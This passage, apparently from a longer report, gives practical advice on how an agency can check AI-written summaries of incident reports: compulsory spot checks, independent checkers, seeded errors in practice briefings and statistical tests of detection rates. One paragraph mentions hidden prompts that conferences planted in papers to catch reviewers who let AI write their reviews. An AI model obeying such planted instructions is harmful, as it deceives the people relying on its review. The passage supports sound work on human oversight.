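The software could refuse to show the next sentence until the head has checked the last one, but this would guarantee only that the head clicks. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a research tool for food scientists that shows a summary of the evidence first and reveals the AI's answer only after the reader ticks a box. The tick certifies that the reader has reviewed the evidence and looked for errors, but they could tick the box without doing either.

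An early study for the tool suggests that checks can easily become superficial. Five people used a simpler interface with no tick-box, and the researchers had altered the system to make mistakes. The participants knew that answers might contain errors, but one checked "a couple of strings of information" and decided that the answer looked right, and another skipped checking when the answer matched their expectations.

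Requiring some checks still seems worthwhile because readers so rarely open sources voluntarily. At the rate in Pew's browsing data, the head would open about two sources a year. Three compulsory checks a week would make 156 a year, and even if the head rushed four-fifths of them, about 31 would be done properly. Requiring checks on all 12 sentences would take longer than the ten minutes available and would probably encourage the head to tick sentences off without checking them.

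The check should also require an answer that can be wrong. The head could pick out the words in the report that support the sentence, or mark the part that has no support, instead of ticking "reviewed". The interface shouldn't then label the sentence "verified", since other readers would take that as a reason not to check it themselves.

### Checking in person or through someone else

The checker has time to examine the records and can get better at finding errors with practice. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a far better result than that of Biro's physicians. Speech recognition errors may be easier to spot because they often produce odd wording, while an AI-written draft can be fluent and wrong. Clinicians can also usually remember the consultation, whereas the checker did not see the leak.

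Readers' experience may also matter. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts, one of which described a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Of the six physicians who worked from that draft, only the least experienced left the false details in. A single error is weak evidence, but it suggests that the newest recruit should not be the one who checks the briefing.

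Delegation adds a risk, because the checker becomes another filter. Like the reviewer of restricted reports, the checker shouldn't work for one of the sites, nor should they belong to the team that bought the summariser. The head may also read less carefully once they hear that somebody has checked everything, so they should keep checking the three random sentences and reading two original reports themselves. If the head finds a mistake in a sentence that the checker passed, they learn about the checker as well as the summariser.

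Some judgements are also hard to delegate because they depend on what the head knows. The checker can establish that 150 reports involve hose couplings, but may not know whether the agency is about to sign a contract with the firm that makes them.

If the agency can afford several checkers, they should work separately and give each sentence a probability of being wrong instead of a pass or fail. In Epping's field experiment, a fifth of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. When the feedback images had the same share of cancerous cells, pooled yes-or-no answers from nine people missed 28% of the cancerous cells. When the researchers pooled probabilities instead and corrected them using cells with known answers, the miss rate was about 9% and the false-alarm rate about 3%. The agency could make a similar correction using seeded errors.

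### Testing the whole arrangement

The easiest test is to check usage logs. They can show whether the head opened the three sentences, how long each check took and whether use declined after the first month. Three checks completed in six seconds would be a clear sign that the head wasn't really checking. But logs can't show whether a reader who spent a minute on a passage drew the right conclusion from it.

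The agency should put seeded errors in practice briefings based on past weeks. Readers open these briefings in the normal interface, with forwarding and printing turned off. When a reader finishes, the software shows them the errors and withdraws the briefing so that nobody acts on it.

Writing good errors takes care. For *SciReview*, a test of AI reviewers, experts inserted a few plausible but serious errors into research texts and explained each one in writing. They excluded trivial mistakes that a reader could look up. The agency could reuse errors the checker has found in real briefings, and should include each kind of failure it wants readers to catch.

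Any summary leaves things out, so before the agency seeds an omission in a practice briefing, it should confirm that most experienced staff would have included the missing fact. The audit of discharge drafts found six omissions, but when physicians wrote the same notes by hand, they left out the same items in 21 of 36 cases.

Readers should know in advance that some briefings contain planted errors. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes a computer scientist who objected that hiding prompts to catch AI-written reviews "presumes bad faith", although a similar trap at another conference had caught hundreds of reviewers misusing AI. Advance notice needn't spoil the exercise, since Chen and Howe's participants were told about the inserted targets and still reported targets more readily.

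If readers find 7 of 20 seeded omissions, the detection rate is 35%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 57%. If they find 35 of 100, the interval narrows to 26% to 45%. Testing only the agency head, with one practice briefing a month containing two omissions, would take ten months to produce 20 results, so the agency should also test deputies and site directors. It should also count the correct sentences that readers flag as wrong, because a reader could catch every false claim by flagging everything.

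The last test is whether readers make better decisions. The agency could take a set of past weeks and have a panel read the records closely and agree on what the head should have done. It would then randomly assign readers the plain briefing or a version with one added feature, give them ten minutes, and ask what they would order. For the week with the hose couplings, a good answer would be to inspect the couplings at every site. Some of the weeks should have sound briefings, because otherwise an interface that made readers doubt everything could score well.

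Small tests will reveal only large differences. If readers found 7 of 20 omissions with one version and 12 of 20 with another, the gap could still be due to chance. The agency would need about 60 results for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement from 35% to 60%. A single agency may need a year or more to collect that many, so agencies that use the same product would benefit from pooling their results.
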